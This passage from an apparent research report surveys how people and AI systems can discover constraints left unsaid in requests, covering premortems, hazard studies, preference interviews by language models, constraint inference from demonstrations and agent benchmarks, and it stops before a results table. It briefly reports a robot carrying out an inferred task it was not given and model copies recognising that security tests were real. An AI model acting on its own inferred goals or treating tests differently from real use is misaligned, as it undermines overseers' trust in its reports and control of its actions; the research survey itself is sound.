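In another of Gettys's experiments, people saw which classes a student had taken and listed the subjects the student might be majoring in. The chance of including the right subject was 34% for one person's list, 43% for a list from four people who talked it over, and 54% for the combined lists of four people who worked separately. An author who wants colleagues to look for missing limits should therefore collect each person's ideas separately before holding a meeting.

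### Prompts that bring violations to mind

One can tell the author that the job has already gone wrong and ask why, instead of asking whether a list is complete. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised this exercise for project teams as the *premortem*, in which the leader announces that the project has failed and each member writes down why. For the candle, one could ask, "It's tomorrow morning, and you're furious with the helper. What happened?" In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer explanations of an event when they took it as certain than when it was only possible, though a longer explanation may still miss the relevant danger.

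Work from Gettys's laboratory suggests a weakness in the exercise. When Rebecca Pliske and Gettys had people explain one outcome of a situation and then suggest others, the later suggestions tended to draw on the same factors as the first explanation. A householder who starts with a burnt curtain may go on to a burnt tablecloth and a burnt shelf and never think of the passport. It probably helps to start over several times with a different kind of failure, such as "nothing burned, but you're still furious".

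Taking another party's perspective may help less than one would hope. In a laboratory study, people played guerrillas in a conflict with the French government and listed what the government might do. Some first imagined the government's aims, and others read a description of them. Neither group's lists differed much from those of people who played the government. This is only indirect evidence on Arbital's suggestion that people find unwelcome options by adopting an opponent's view, because everyone in the study already knew there was an opponent.

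Chemical engineers use a more systematic method. In a *hazard and operability study*, a team goes through a plant's design and combines each intended condition, such as the flow in a pipe, with a fixed set of *guide words*. "No flow", "more flow" and "reverse flow" each prompt the team to ask what could cause the change and what would follow. The table applies four common guide words to the candle, using invented examples of violations.

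| Guide word | Question about the request | Violation it could bring to mind |
|---|---|---|
| More | What if the flame heats more than the wick? | the curtain catches fire |
| As well as | What else could change? | soot marks the ceiling |
| Other than | What if the helper uses something other than the usual materials? | a passport catches the wax |
| Part of | What if the helper does only part of the job? | nobody stays to put the candle out |

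One of Gettys's experiments gives some reason to prefer such abstract prompts to a list of past accidents. Students given general strategies for a shortage problem could turn them into specific proposals, but students given specific proposals had trouble finding the general idea behind them and using it to produce others. By analogy, "other than the usual materials" may lead an author to think of passports, violins and heirloom boxes, while "don't use the passport" may lead only to other documents.

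Experts' mistakes can also suggest general prompts. Slovic and colleagues list several kinds, including the failure to foresee that one event could disable several safeguards at once. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, the control cables for the reactor's safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems. Someone reviewing almost any plan could ask, "What could defeat all our precautions at once?"

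Unlike guide words, which start from the task, the *generic-parts technique* starts from the objects. The psychologist Tony McCaffrey published it in 2012 as a way to overcome functional fixedness. The solver divides an object into parts and asks whether each part can be divided further and whether its description implies a use. If it does, the solver redescribes the part using only its material, shape and size. A candle's "wick" implies burning, so it becomes a length of string. In one of McCaffrey's problems, people have to fasten two heavy steel rings together using a candle, a match and a steel cube. Melted wax is too weak, but the string inside the candle is strong enough to tie them.

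People who had learned the technique solved 67% more problems than a control group. The problems depended on noticing an obscure feature of an object, which the technique trains people to do, so the gain would probably be smaller on other kinds of problems. McCaffrey also tested people solving problems, not people writing requests. Still, a householder who redescribes the heirloom tack box as "thin wooden panels that a tack can pierce" has the information needed to see that the box could be tacked up as a shelf and that doing so would damage it.

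### From a refused option to a written rule

With all these prompts, the author has to think up the violations. Recognising a violation is easier, just as the parties to a contract in the officious bystander test snap "Oh, of course!" when a bystander suggests a term they left out. An interviewer can therefore describe specific actions and ask the author to accept or refuse each.

Suppose a householder asks a helper to make room in the freezer for Saturday's party food. The interviewer proposes throwing away a full, unlabelled tub of home-made soup, and the householder refuses. The rule behind the refusal might be to keep unlabelled food, home-made food or full containers. The interviewer should next propose throwing away items that only some of these rules would protect.

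| Proposal: throw away ... | Answer | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| a half-empty bag of shop-bought peas | accept | unlabelled, home-made, full |
| a full, unlabelled tub of home-made soup | refuse | unlabelled, home-made, full |
| a full, labelled tub of home-made stew | refuse | home-made, full |
| a full, labelled box of shop-bought pizzas | accept | home-made |

The first answer also rules out a ban on throwing away any food. After the fourth answer, the interviewer can propose the wording "Don't throw away home-made food" and ask the householder to confirm it. The new rule goes into K and also covers food that neither of them mentioned, such as a home-made lasagne.

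If each question rules out half of the remaining rules, four questions are enough to pick one rule out of 16 (2⁴ = 16). This works only if the right rule is on the list, a single rule explains all the answers, and the householder answers consistently. Even then, no number of questions about food would reveal that the householder objects to a helper taking out the freezer's drawers and leaving them in the yard.

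### Language models as interviewers

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a language model could find out what a person wanted by asking open questions, asking yes-or-no questions or inventing borderline cases for the person to judge. The topics included which articles someone would like to read and when it is right to steal a loaf of bread. The answers were often more useful for predicting people's later judgements than instructions people wrote themselves. Participants also said that the interview took less effort than writing a prompt and raised considerations they had not anticipated. The last finding suggests that interviews could help people state unwritten constraints, but it rests on self-reports, and most of the topics involved preferences more than dangers.

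Li and colleagues relied on prompting. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively*, trained a model to ask better questions. They started with 519 templates for writing tasks, such as planning maths lessons, from 266 professionals in 25 fields. Each template included an objective, some background facts, a recommended procedure and a description of the finished document. The model was given only the objective and the facts. A second model played the user and used the hidden parts to answer the first model's questions.

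Training used reinforcement learning. Let H be the set of hidden sentences and A(q) the sentences that the simulated user would rely on to answer question q. The reward was

r(q) = 1 if A(q) and H have at least one sentence in common, and 0 otherwise.

Huang and colleagues chose this rule because it would be hard to tell from the finished document's score which question had helped. The rule is crude because a question that uncovers one hidden sentence counts as much as one that uncovers ten. After up to five questions, GPT-4o wrote the document, and another model checked it against a list of the professionals' requirements. The table shows the average share of requirements met.

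| Model asking the questions | Share met |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained with the reward | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, trained on questions from real meetings | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, no extra training | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o, trained to imitate invented interviews | 0.47 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, trained to imitate invented interviews | 0.46 |

The improvement required only a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Imitating interviews made both models slightly worse. The trained model's advantage depended on the field. In social science, the trained model scored 0.83, while GPT-4o scored 0.46 without asking anything. In technology, the scores were 0.53 and 0.41.

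Three people with graduate-level backgrounds compared the trained model's questions with those of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 30 tasks. They preferred the trained model's questions 62% of the time and o3-mini's 20%. But their instructions were to favour questions that would inspire further thought, which is different from finding out what someone wants. One of the questions for a teacher planning maths lessons begins "How can I create a flexible lesson-plan framework". This is a request for advice and doesn't prompt the teacher to state a requirement, though a teacher might find it stimulating.

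### Who thinks of the violation?

The simulated users in this study could answer only from text that professionals had written, so the training teaches a model to find things that someone knows but has not said. If no professional had thought of a danger, the hidden text would not mention it and a question about it would earn no reward, even if all of them would have readily agreed, when asked, that it mattered. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their reward misses some sensible questions, which is partly why they brought in human judges.

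Every method that relies on questions has the same difficulty, because the interviewer must now imagine the violations instead of the author. If g is the probability that someone or something proposes a violation, and r is the probability that the author recognises it as unacceptable, then the limit gets written down with a probability of about g × r. Showing authors concrete candidates can bring r close to 1, but if g is 0.02, even perfect recognition catches only one such violation in 50.

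A language model may be a better source of candidate constraints than a tired householder. But Deng and colleagues found overlap between sessions, so repeating the interview may add little unless each session receives a different persona. *AM-Bench* reports that agents' own questions do little to recover missing constraints.

The candidates that matter most are the ones the solver is about to carry out, so an agent could plan the job first and show the author its plan before doing anything irreversible. Nobody then has to predict what a strange solver will come up with, because the plan already exists. Many of the professionals in the study by Petridis and colleagues asked for something similar when they told an AI to stop and check in. But an agent may change its plan after hundreds of steps, and the author can refuse only what they can see in the plan. "Remove unused files from shared storage"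 sounds harmless to someone who doesn't know that another team still needs them.

### The cost of asking

At 20 seconds each, 100 questions about the candle would take over half an hour, for a job of two minutes. A question is worth asking if

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that the answer prevents a loss, L is the size of the loss and c is the cost of answering. Suppose that p is one in 1,000. If the loss would take ten hours to put right, the question saves 36 seconds on average and is worth its 20. If the loss would take one hour, it saves less than four seconds and isn't. A broad question, such as whether the helper may throw away anything without checking, often has a higher p because it covers many violations at once.

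Another drawback of longer lists of candidates is that their average quality tends to be lower. In *Option generation in decision making* (Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä, 2015), 141 undergraduates suggested solutions to three practical problems, including a parking shortage. People who produced more options had a better best option, but the average quality of their options was lower. An interviewer that generates many candidates will likewise probably find more of the important violations, but mixed in with many silly ones. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the untrained GPT-4o gained little after three rounds of questions, and the trained model's results peaked at five rounds.

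Questions can also make authors too cautious. Slovic and colleagues point out that discussing an unlikely hazard makes it easier to imagine, and so makes it seem more probable, regardless of the evidence. In their example, scientists raised hypothetical dangers of recombinant DNA research and soon regretted it, because people treated the dangers as real in the public debate. Similarly, an interview in which a householder considers 30 ways a candle could start a fire may lead them to mistakenly forbid any flame near a wall.

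Finally, people will usually answer a question even when they don't already have an opinion. Slovic and colleagues report an experiment in which the wording of a question greatly changed the answers. One group estimated how many of every 100,000 people with influenza die of it, and their average answer was 393. Another group was told how many people had caught influenza and estimated how many had died, and their answers worked out to 6 per 100,000. The researchers could check these estimates against the true figure, which was 1, but nobody can look up whether a householder minds screw holes.

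An interviewer can at least ask about an important limit in two different ways, some time apart. If the answers about the screw holes conflict, the helper should treat neither as a firm rule and ask again with the bracket held against the wall.

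## Learning unwritten constraints from demonstrations

People's actions also reveal their unwritten constraints. A helper who can't get a clear answer about screw holes could look at how the householder has hung pictures. If every picture hangs from an adhesive strip, including heavy ones that keep falling down, the householder probably doesn't want holes in the wall.

In *constraint inference*, a program does this reasoning by observing people's behaviour and estimating which actions or situations they treat as forbidden. The practical motive, according to *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), is that users can't realistically program in every constraint a robot should obey across all its tasks.

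### How an untaken path becomes evidence

Suppose a robot watches someone carry shopping from their car to their kitchen so that it can take over the job. The usual route goes round the side of the house and takes 4 units of time and effort combined. A shortcut through the front room takes 2. The person makes ten trips and uses the usual route every time.

The standard model assumes that people mostly choose cheap paths but sometimes choose expensive ones. The probability that a person takes path ξ is

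P(ξ) = e^(−cost(ξ)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of e^(−cost) over all the paths the person could take. Researchers call this the maximum-entropy model, because it treats behaviour as random except where the evidence shows a pattern. It dates from 2008 and is still in use, for example in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026).

Let F be the set of things the person treats as forbidden. The sum excludes any path that involves something in F, which makes every remaining path more probable. The table shows the effect on the shopping trips.

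| | Front room allowed | Front room forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut's term in the sum, e⁻² | 0.135 | none |
| Usual route's term, e⁻⁴ | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Z | 0.154 | 0.018 |
| Probability of the usual route on one trip | 0.119 | 1 |
| Probability of the usual route on all ten trips | 0.0000000006 | 1 |

The ten trips are about 1.7 billion times more likely if the front room is banned than if it isn't. Even if the robot initially gave a ban odds of one in a million, it should now favour a ban by about 1,700 to 1.

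This conclusion depends on the costs being right. If the householder finds the front room awkward with heavy bags, the shortcut might really cost them 6. The probability of their taking the usual route would then be 0.88 on each trip and 0.28 on all ten, and a ban would make the data only 3.6 times as likely. Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, point out that it is hard to tell whether someone is obeying a constraint, pursuing a reward or doing both. (In this literature, a reward is a cost with the sign reversed.) According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), methods therefore usually assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that best explains the behaviour.

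### Finding the most likely ban

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to do this when there are many possible constraints. For N demonstrations, the probability of the data is

P(data | F) = e^(−total cost of the demonstrated paths) / Z(F)^N

if no demonstration breaks F, and zero if one does. The numerator doesn't depend on F. The best explanation is therefore the F that makes Z(F) as small as possible without ruling out anything the person did. In other words, it removes the paths that the model most expected and nobody took.

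Without further restriction, this rule bans everything the person didn't do. If a householder didn't sing while carrying the shopping, the rule would treat singing as forbidden. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding simple constraints one at a time. Each constraint bans one state (such as being in a particular place), one action, or one feature (such as walking on carpet). Their method has five steps.

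1. Start with a map of the task, the costs and an empty F.
2. For each candidate constraint, calculate what share of paths would break it if people behaved as the formula predicts.
3. Discard any candidate that a demonstration breaks.
4. Add the remaining candidate with the largest share to F.
5. Recalculate the shares and repeat, stopping when another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and observed behaviour.

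Adding constraints one at a time can miss the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that the constraints chosen this way always remove at least 63% as much probability as the best set of the same size would.

They first tested the method with 100 simulated demonstrations on a nine-by-nine grid, where the task was to get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. The method recovered constraints of all three kinds but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. Someone heading for the bottom-right corner would hardly ever make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban.

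Demonstrations provide little evidence for many unwritten constraints, because even someone indifferent to them would rarely violate them. Suppose a householder has 100 equally handy sheets of material for catching wax, one of which is an open passport. Someone who didn't care about passports would still pick another sheet 99% of the time, and would have about a 90% chance of avoiding the passport ten times in a row. Ten demonstrations that avoid the passport are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely with a ban on using it as without one, although the householder would certainly affirm the ban.

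In the second test, 16 volunteers walked to a fixed point around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry had estimated the costs from walks across the same floor without the obstacle. Their method detected an obstacle in the middle, though it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and added three constraints that didn't exist. The volunteers could see the obstacle, so the test did not involve people avoiding an area because they hadn't thought of going there.

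### Softer constraints and recent results

If the householder avoids the front room on nine trips but hurries through it on the tenth, a strict ban on the room gives the data a probability of zero, so the method has to discard the ban. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) allows *soft constraints*, which add a penalty to a path's cost instead of removing the path. For nine usual trips and one shortcut, the best-fitting penalty is 4.2. It raises the shortcut's cost from 2 to 6.2, which is 2.2 more than the usual route's cost and makes the usual route nine times as likely (e^2.2 ≈ 9).

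Gaurav and colleagues use "soft" in another sense, to mean a limit that holds on average. Their example is a limit of 3 units of energy, where a person could use more on one trip and make up for it by using less on the next. Their program finds the most rewarding behaviour that the current constraint allows, then adjusts the constraint to exclude the behaviours found so far while keeping the expert's behaviour within the limit. It repeats these steps until its behaviour resembles the expert's. On four small simulated tasks, it recovered constraints closer to the true ones than two earlier methods did.

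Gaurav and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of their method ends up behaving like the expert, because it eventually excludes all other behaviour. This is useful if the expert is nearly perfect. With an imperfect expert, they expect the method to infer false constraints that make the expert's behaviour look optimal. A person with functional fixedness is an imperfect expert, so the method would learn their habits as constraints.

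Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, also warn that constraint learning tends to forbid everything the expert did not do. They reduce the problem by combining demonstrations of different tasks. A kitchen robot should avoid breaking plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table, but most other actions that a person avoids while making a sandwich are acceptable and appear in some other task. But fixedness can persist across tasks. A person who sees a violin only as something to play won't use it to prop a door, weigh down papers or reach a shelf, and a learner could easily conclude that these uses are forbidden.

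The newest results show that these methods work well when the expert overlooks nothing. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) train a program to predict how a robot moves, using only recordings of safe behaviour. The program makes small random changes to the expert's actions and predicts the results. If a changed version would have earned more reward than the expert did, the program treats it as probably forbidden.

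In four simulated mazes, Zhang and colleagues compared the predicted forbidden region with the true one, dividing the area of their overlap by the total area they covered. The average score was 0.707, with 1 being a perfect match. The best earlier method scored 0.425, even though it also had access to recordings of possibly unsafe behaviour. On five simulated robot tasks, robots trained with the new method broke the hidden constraints 34.6% to 96.8% less often than those trained with the earlier one. In a task with a four-legged robot, violations fell from 82 to 15 steps in every 1,000.

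The method relies on a short proof that if the expert took the best path the constraints allow, any better path must break a constraint. Zhang and colleagues don't expect experts to be perfect in practice and treat the result as a guide. In the shopping example, the program would find that going through the front room is better and mark the room as forbidden. This is correct if the householder is protecting a carpet, but wrong if they have never thought of going that way.

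The program in Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, is less strict. It scores each action on both its expected reward and the apparent safety of the situation, so it can take a promising step that might be unsafe. This compromise will permit some welcome inventions and some harm, and the demonstrations alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

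Learned constraints may also reflect what the demonstrator is physically able to do. The "backward reachable tube" in the title of *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) is the set of situations from which a failure can no longer be avoided. A driver who must not hit a wall also avoids being within a few metres of it at high speed, because it would be too late to brake. A robot that copied the driver's limit would hit the wall if its brakes were weaker than the driver's, and would stop earlier than necessary if they were stronger.

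### Rejected, or never considered

In the notation of this report, people choose from C ∩ E, the options that came to mind and that they accept. The probability of a path is therefore

P(ξ) = e^(−cost(ξ)) / (sum of e^(−cost) over the paths in C ∩ E).

If the householder refuses to walk on the front-room carpet, the shortcut is outside E. If they think of the front room as a place for guests and have never considered carrying shopping through it, the shortcut is outside C. Either way, the shortcut drops out of the sum and the usual route has a probability of 1. Both explanations therefore make the demonstrations 1.7 billion times as likely as an unrestricted choice does.

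Ten thousand more trips could make the robot almost certain that something keeps the householder out of the front room, but they wouldn't help it tell whether the householder avoids the room because of the carpet or never thought of going there. Preferring the simpler explanation is unlikely to help either, since the two are about equally simple. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) states the general problem in its title.

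The robot still has to choose a route. If it copies the householder, the carpet stays clean, but the robot will never use the front room even if the householder would be delighted by the idea. If it assumes an oversight, it may leave mud on the carpet every week. Suppose that the shortcut saves 2 if the householder had only overlooked it, and causes damage worth 200 if they object. Let q be the probability that they object. The shortcut is worth taking only if

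(1 − q) × 2 > q × 200,

which requires q to be below about 1%. A cautious robot will therefore copy the avoidance unless it has good evidence of an oversight, and that evidence has to come from somewhere other than more of the same trips. It could ask the householder, for example.

A learner could also change the circumstances of the demonstration. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that chooses the start and end points of the next demonstration to reveal as much as possible about the constraint. A similar method might show whether a person is avoiding the front room on purpose or has overlooked it. If scaffolding blocks the side of the house and the only other route is a long walk round the block, someone who had never considered the front room would have a good reason to think again. Someone protecting the carpet would probably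 take the long way, unless the detour was so bad that they decided the carpet mattered less.

Watching more people helps if they share the same limits but differ in what occurs to them. Suppose one visitor in ten would think of using the front room, and would use it if that were acceptable. If 30 visitors all avoid it, oversight is an unlikely explanation, because all 30 would miss it only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The method is less useful for stranger options, which fewer people think of. If only one visitor in 1,000 would think of using the front room, the same confidence would require over 3,000 visitors.

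### When the learner misjudges the choices

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, studied what happens when a robot is wrong about the options a person was choosing from, an error they call *choice set misspecification*. In their example, a shop sells an expensive pack of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheaper pack that contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

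They sorted such errors into five classes, based on whether the person had considered the best option available and how the set of options the robot assumed compares with the person's real set. The assumed set can be too small, too large, or partly different, with each set containing something the other lacks.

They tested the classes with simulated people and robots on four 20-by-20 grids containing lava. The person demonstrated the best path among their own options, and the robot used it to estimate how much the person minded lava and delay. The robot then planned its own path. *Regret* is the reward lost because the robot was wrong about the person's options, so a negative figure means the mistake increased the reward. Each average in the table comes from 24 cases.

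| Had the person considered the best option? | Robot's assumed set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | partly different | −0.001 |
| No | too large | 0.228 |
| No | partly different | 2.059 |

When the person had considered the best option, the errors did almost no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the first two kinds can cancel out exactly. Suppose the robot is wrong about which options the person considered, but the person would choose the same path from either set. The expected regret is zero if swapping the two sets turns a harmful error into a helpful one of the same size, and both are equally likely. In practice they won't be equally likely if people regularly overlook options, because a robot that lists every possible action will nearly always assume the person considered more options than they did.

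Functional fixedness belongs mainly in the fourth row, since the person misses the best option and the robot assumes they considered it. The average harm there was moderate. But the median regret was zero in every class, because the robot usually chose an equally good path despite its mistake.

The last row is much worse, with regret as high as 24.7. In one example, the person had thought of only two bad paths and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list contained this path and several better ones, but not the worse path the person had rejected. Because the chosen path was the longest on its list and had the most lava, the robot inferred that the person wanted as much of both as possible. If its list had included the rejected path, it would at least have inferred that the person was avoiding lava.

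Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest that designers have robots overestimate rather than underestimate the options a person considered, which makes this kind of reversal less likely. The drawback for unwritten constraints is that the more options a robot believes someone considered, the more oversights it will treat as refusals. That may be worth accepting if the alternative is a robot that seeks out lava, but the robot would still leave the tack box unused because the person overlooked it.

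Most of these experiments used randomly chosen sets. Freedman and colleagues also tested one based on a plausible human bias, that people hear "goal" as "end" and so consider only paths that finish at the goal. The best path in that grid avoided lava but did not finish at the goal, so the simulated person overlooked it and demonstrated a long route through lava instead. The robot was mistaken about only that one path, but its regret was 0.666.

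### What people have left intact

A robot can also learn from a room in which it has never seen anyone act. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to say that it shouldn't break the vase on the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact. The robot can infer that she probably cares about the vase, since otherwise she would probably have knocked it over by now.

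The calculation compares different accounts of what Alice values. Let θ stand for one such account, and s₀ for the state of the room when the robot arrives. The probability of finding the room like this is

P(s₀ | θ) = sum of P(τ | θ) over every history τ that ends in s₀.

The robot looks for the θ that makes this probability highest. Suppose a person who doesn't care about vases has a 50% chance of breaking this one each time they cross the room. After ten walks, the chance that it is still intact would be 1 in 1,024. A person who does care would nearly always leave it intact, so the unbroken vase is strong evidence that Alice cares. A carpet looks the same after being walked on whether or not she minds, so its condition is little evidence either way.

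In small simulated rooms, the robot avoided the vase but walked across the carpet. It could also learn that some changes were welcome. In one room, a toy train needed batteries to keep running. One of the two batteries was gone and the train was still working, so the robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and put in the other battery. Two simpler methods, which penalised changes to the room or the loss of future possibilities, treated using the battery as damage. In another room, the robot had no instructions, but it saw apples in a basket near some trees and began picking more. Shah and colleagues point out that this may be undesirable, because a robot might carry out an inferred task instead of the one Alice gave it.

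This evidence can cover actions that Alice could never perform. The robot learns that broken vases are bad, and that also applies to a vase it crushes with a mechanical arm that no human has. A learned ban on an action, such as "don't walk through the middle of the room", would not prevent the robot from crushing the vase. Limits on outcomes therefore transfer better to a solver with unfamiliar abilities, provided people could have caused the same outcome another way.

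An intact object is no evidence that people care about it if they couldn't have broken it. Shah and colleagues tested a robot in a room where a vase stood far from any sensible route between a person's starting point and her destination. The robot knew where she had started, so it gave the unbroken vase almost no weight and broke it on the way to its own destination. They also give the example of atmospheric oxygen, which people badly want to keep but which would be there whatever they had done, so its presence reveals nothing about their wishes. Shah and colleagues note that this limitation matters little for a household robot but could matter for more capable systems.

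An undamaged passport is a similar case. People rarely have a reason to put tacks through a passport, so finding one intact is only weak evidence that its owner would object to using it to catch wax. Finding it in a locked fireproof box is much better evidence, because someone had to go to some trouble to put it there. The owner may have been thinking only of fire and burglars, but the precaution shows how much they value the passport, which is also a reason not to put tacks through it.

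In the experiments, the robot knew exactly how each room worked, and the researchers had chosen which features it should notice, such as the number of broken vases. A robot in a real house would have neither advantage. The robot in the experiments still needed a reasonable estimate of how long Alice had been there. When it greatly overestimated this time in the battery room, it had to suppose that she had waited until almost the last moment to put in the first battery, and it learned less about what she wanted.

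### Reading a reward in its original setting

A written reward is also evidence of what its author wants, but mainly for the settings the author had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a way for a robot to take this into account. In the paper's example, an engineer expects a robot to cross grass and dirt. She writes a reward that makes it head quickly for a target and prefer dirt to grass. The robot later encounters lava, which she hadn't considered, and may drive straight through it if it follows the reward literally.

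*Inverse reward design* assumes that the engineer chose a reward that would produce good behaviour in the training setting. Let r̃ be the reward she wrote and w the weights she really gives to each kind of terrain. The method assumes that

P(r̃ | w) ∝ e^(β × V),

where V is how well, judged by w, a robot following r̃ would do in the training setting, and β is how good the engineer is at writing rewards. The robot then works backwards from r̃ to the likely values of w.

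The training setting contains no lava, so calculating V multiplies the weight on lava by zero. An engineer who hates lava and one who loves it could have written the same reward. The robot therefore learns a lot about grass and dirt but remains as uncertain about lava as at the start.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this uncertainty with a cautious planner, which picks the path whose worst plausible outcome is best. Suppose each square of lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10, and crossing two squares would save 3 points of travel. The worst outcome of crossing is 3 − 20 = −17, so the robot goes round. In simulated tests on maps with 5% lava, robots using this method entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. The cautious robots still avoided lava when they had only raw sensor readings and no label for it. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first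 sorted every square into grass, dirt or target. The literal robots went wrong because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one square of lava as the target. The classifier's labels made it harder for the cautious robots to infer from the reward what the engineer wanted and where that was uncertain.

Unlike the other methods, inverse reward design doesn't require anyone to have avoided lava, or even to have been able to reach it. It can therefore make a robot cautious about the results of an action that no person could perform, as long as those results look unlike anything in the training setting. But it cannot distinguish good results from bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" for the same reason it avoids lava. They expect the robot will need to ask the designer about its uncertainties.

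Inverse reward design also assumes that a reward produces good behaviour in the setting it was written for, which can be wrong. The robot arm that turned over a Lego block did so in just such a setting, and the method would take the upturned block as a sign of what the designers wanted. The method models mistakes in reward writing as random, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic mistakes to later work. A designer who always thinks of "the bottom" of a block as whichever side is underneath makes a systematic mistake.

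Everyday requests also don't list the settings the speaker had in mind. A helper asked to fix a candle to the wall can't tell whether the householder was picturing a bare wall or the one beside the window. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combines the rewards as separate pieces of evidence. A householder could similarly walk from room to room and say where the candle should go in each. Seeing the curtains would make the householder more likely to mention them.

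## How well language models infer what was left unsaid

A householder who walks past the curtains may remember to mention them. A language model has never seen the room, but people have often written about the danger of candles near curtains. Fire services warn against it, and newspapers report fires that started this way. The model's training text came from millions of people, many of them writing just after something had gone wrong, while the request came from one person at one moment.

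Complaints, laws and accident reports state limits that hardly anyone would put in a request. Together they cover far more than one person would think of, as did the pooled answers in Gettys's parking study. A model trained on many people's writing may have learned many of these limits, including some that the person making a request never thought of.

Text often records reasons too. Probably few people have written that a passport shouldn't be used to catch candle wax, but plenty have written that a damaged passport can cause trouble at a border. A model could combine this with the fact that tacks make holes, and might infer a limit that appears nowhere in its training text. An agent has to look around or ask to learn limits it can't infer this way, such as those that arise because this particular tack box belonged to the householder's grandmother or because another team still needs a certain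 file.

### Knowing a limit and applying it

Asking a model whether a candle may go under a curtain is an easy test, because the question mentions the curtain. The officious bystander helps a householder in the same way, by asking about it. During a task, nobody mentions the curtain, so the model must have learned the limit, recall it at the right step, and act on it. Suppose, for illustration, that the probabilities of these three things are 0.99, 0.7 and 0.9, each given the one before. A model that answers 99% of questions about limits correctly would then respect only about 62% of the limits in practice (0.99 × 0.7 × 0.9).

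*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe. A model may lack the ability, have it but not use it unprompted, or represent the right belief internally without acting on it. One possible explanation is that models use the relevant knowledge only when a situation looks like a theory-of-mind problem. By analogy, a model might use what it knows about fire safety only when a request looks like a question about it.

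Several experiments compare what language models can recognise with how they act. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models often recognised ambiguity in questions when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered without seeking clarification when asked the questions themselves. Giving the models relevant documents made them even less likely to ask. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in simple grid worlds described in text. A model's reports or internal activity often contained information about the state of the world, but its moves reflected this information less reliably.

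Reasoning before acting can narrow the gap between recognising what a task needs and doing it. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compared models' judgements about whether a task needed an external tool with whether they used one. On one set of tasks that all needed a tool, a version of the model Qwen3 often recognised the need but then didn't use the tool. Such cases were 42.58 percentage points more common than the reverse, in which the model used a tool it had judged unnecessary. In the version trained to reason at length, the difference was only 1.96 points.

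Even a written rule may have little effect on what an agent does. *MetaAct* (2026) reports that putting a rule in the prompt left violations largely unchanged. Turning the same rule into a program that blocked forbidden actions reduced the violation rate to 1% in a simulated online shop and to zero in simulated science tasks. Such a program helps only once someone has identified the rule.

Agents may also pay less attention to the request than one would expect. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through a job and let models ask what the task was. GPT-5.6 Sol carried on with an ordinary action in 94.6% of its responses in a simulated shop and 36.7% in a science simulation. Carrying on was sometimes reasonable, because the earlier steps were still visible and may have made the next one obvious. But an agent that mainly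 continues what it has been doing is unlikely to consider what the person who wrote the request would object to.

These experiments concern ambiguity, tools and stated rules, so they are only indirect evidence about limits an author left out. The closest comparison is Anthropic's investigation of its security tests, where separate copies of Mythos 5 recognised signs that a system was real, which the model doing the task had rarely acknowledged. A direct test would give one copy of a model an everyday task and ask another copy whether the task's author would accept each action the first one took. If the second copy objected to an action, the first had probably failed to apply a limit it could identify.

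### When the constraints are missing

*AM-Bench*, from October 2026, measures what agents do when different parts of a request are missing or ambiguous. It has 48 computer tasks, such as scheduling meetings, repairing software and setting folder permissions. Each task has a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four *harnesses*, for a total of 20,160 runs. A harness is the software that gives a model information and tools and carries out its commands.

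A run counts as complete if the agent produced the required result and followed the required steps, and as compliant if the agent broke none of the constraints. A run succeeds only if it is both complete and compliant. The scoring always uses the constraints from the complete version, even when the agent never received them. The table gives percentages of runs, except for the last column, which gives percentage points.

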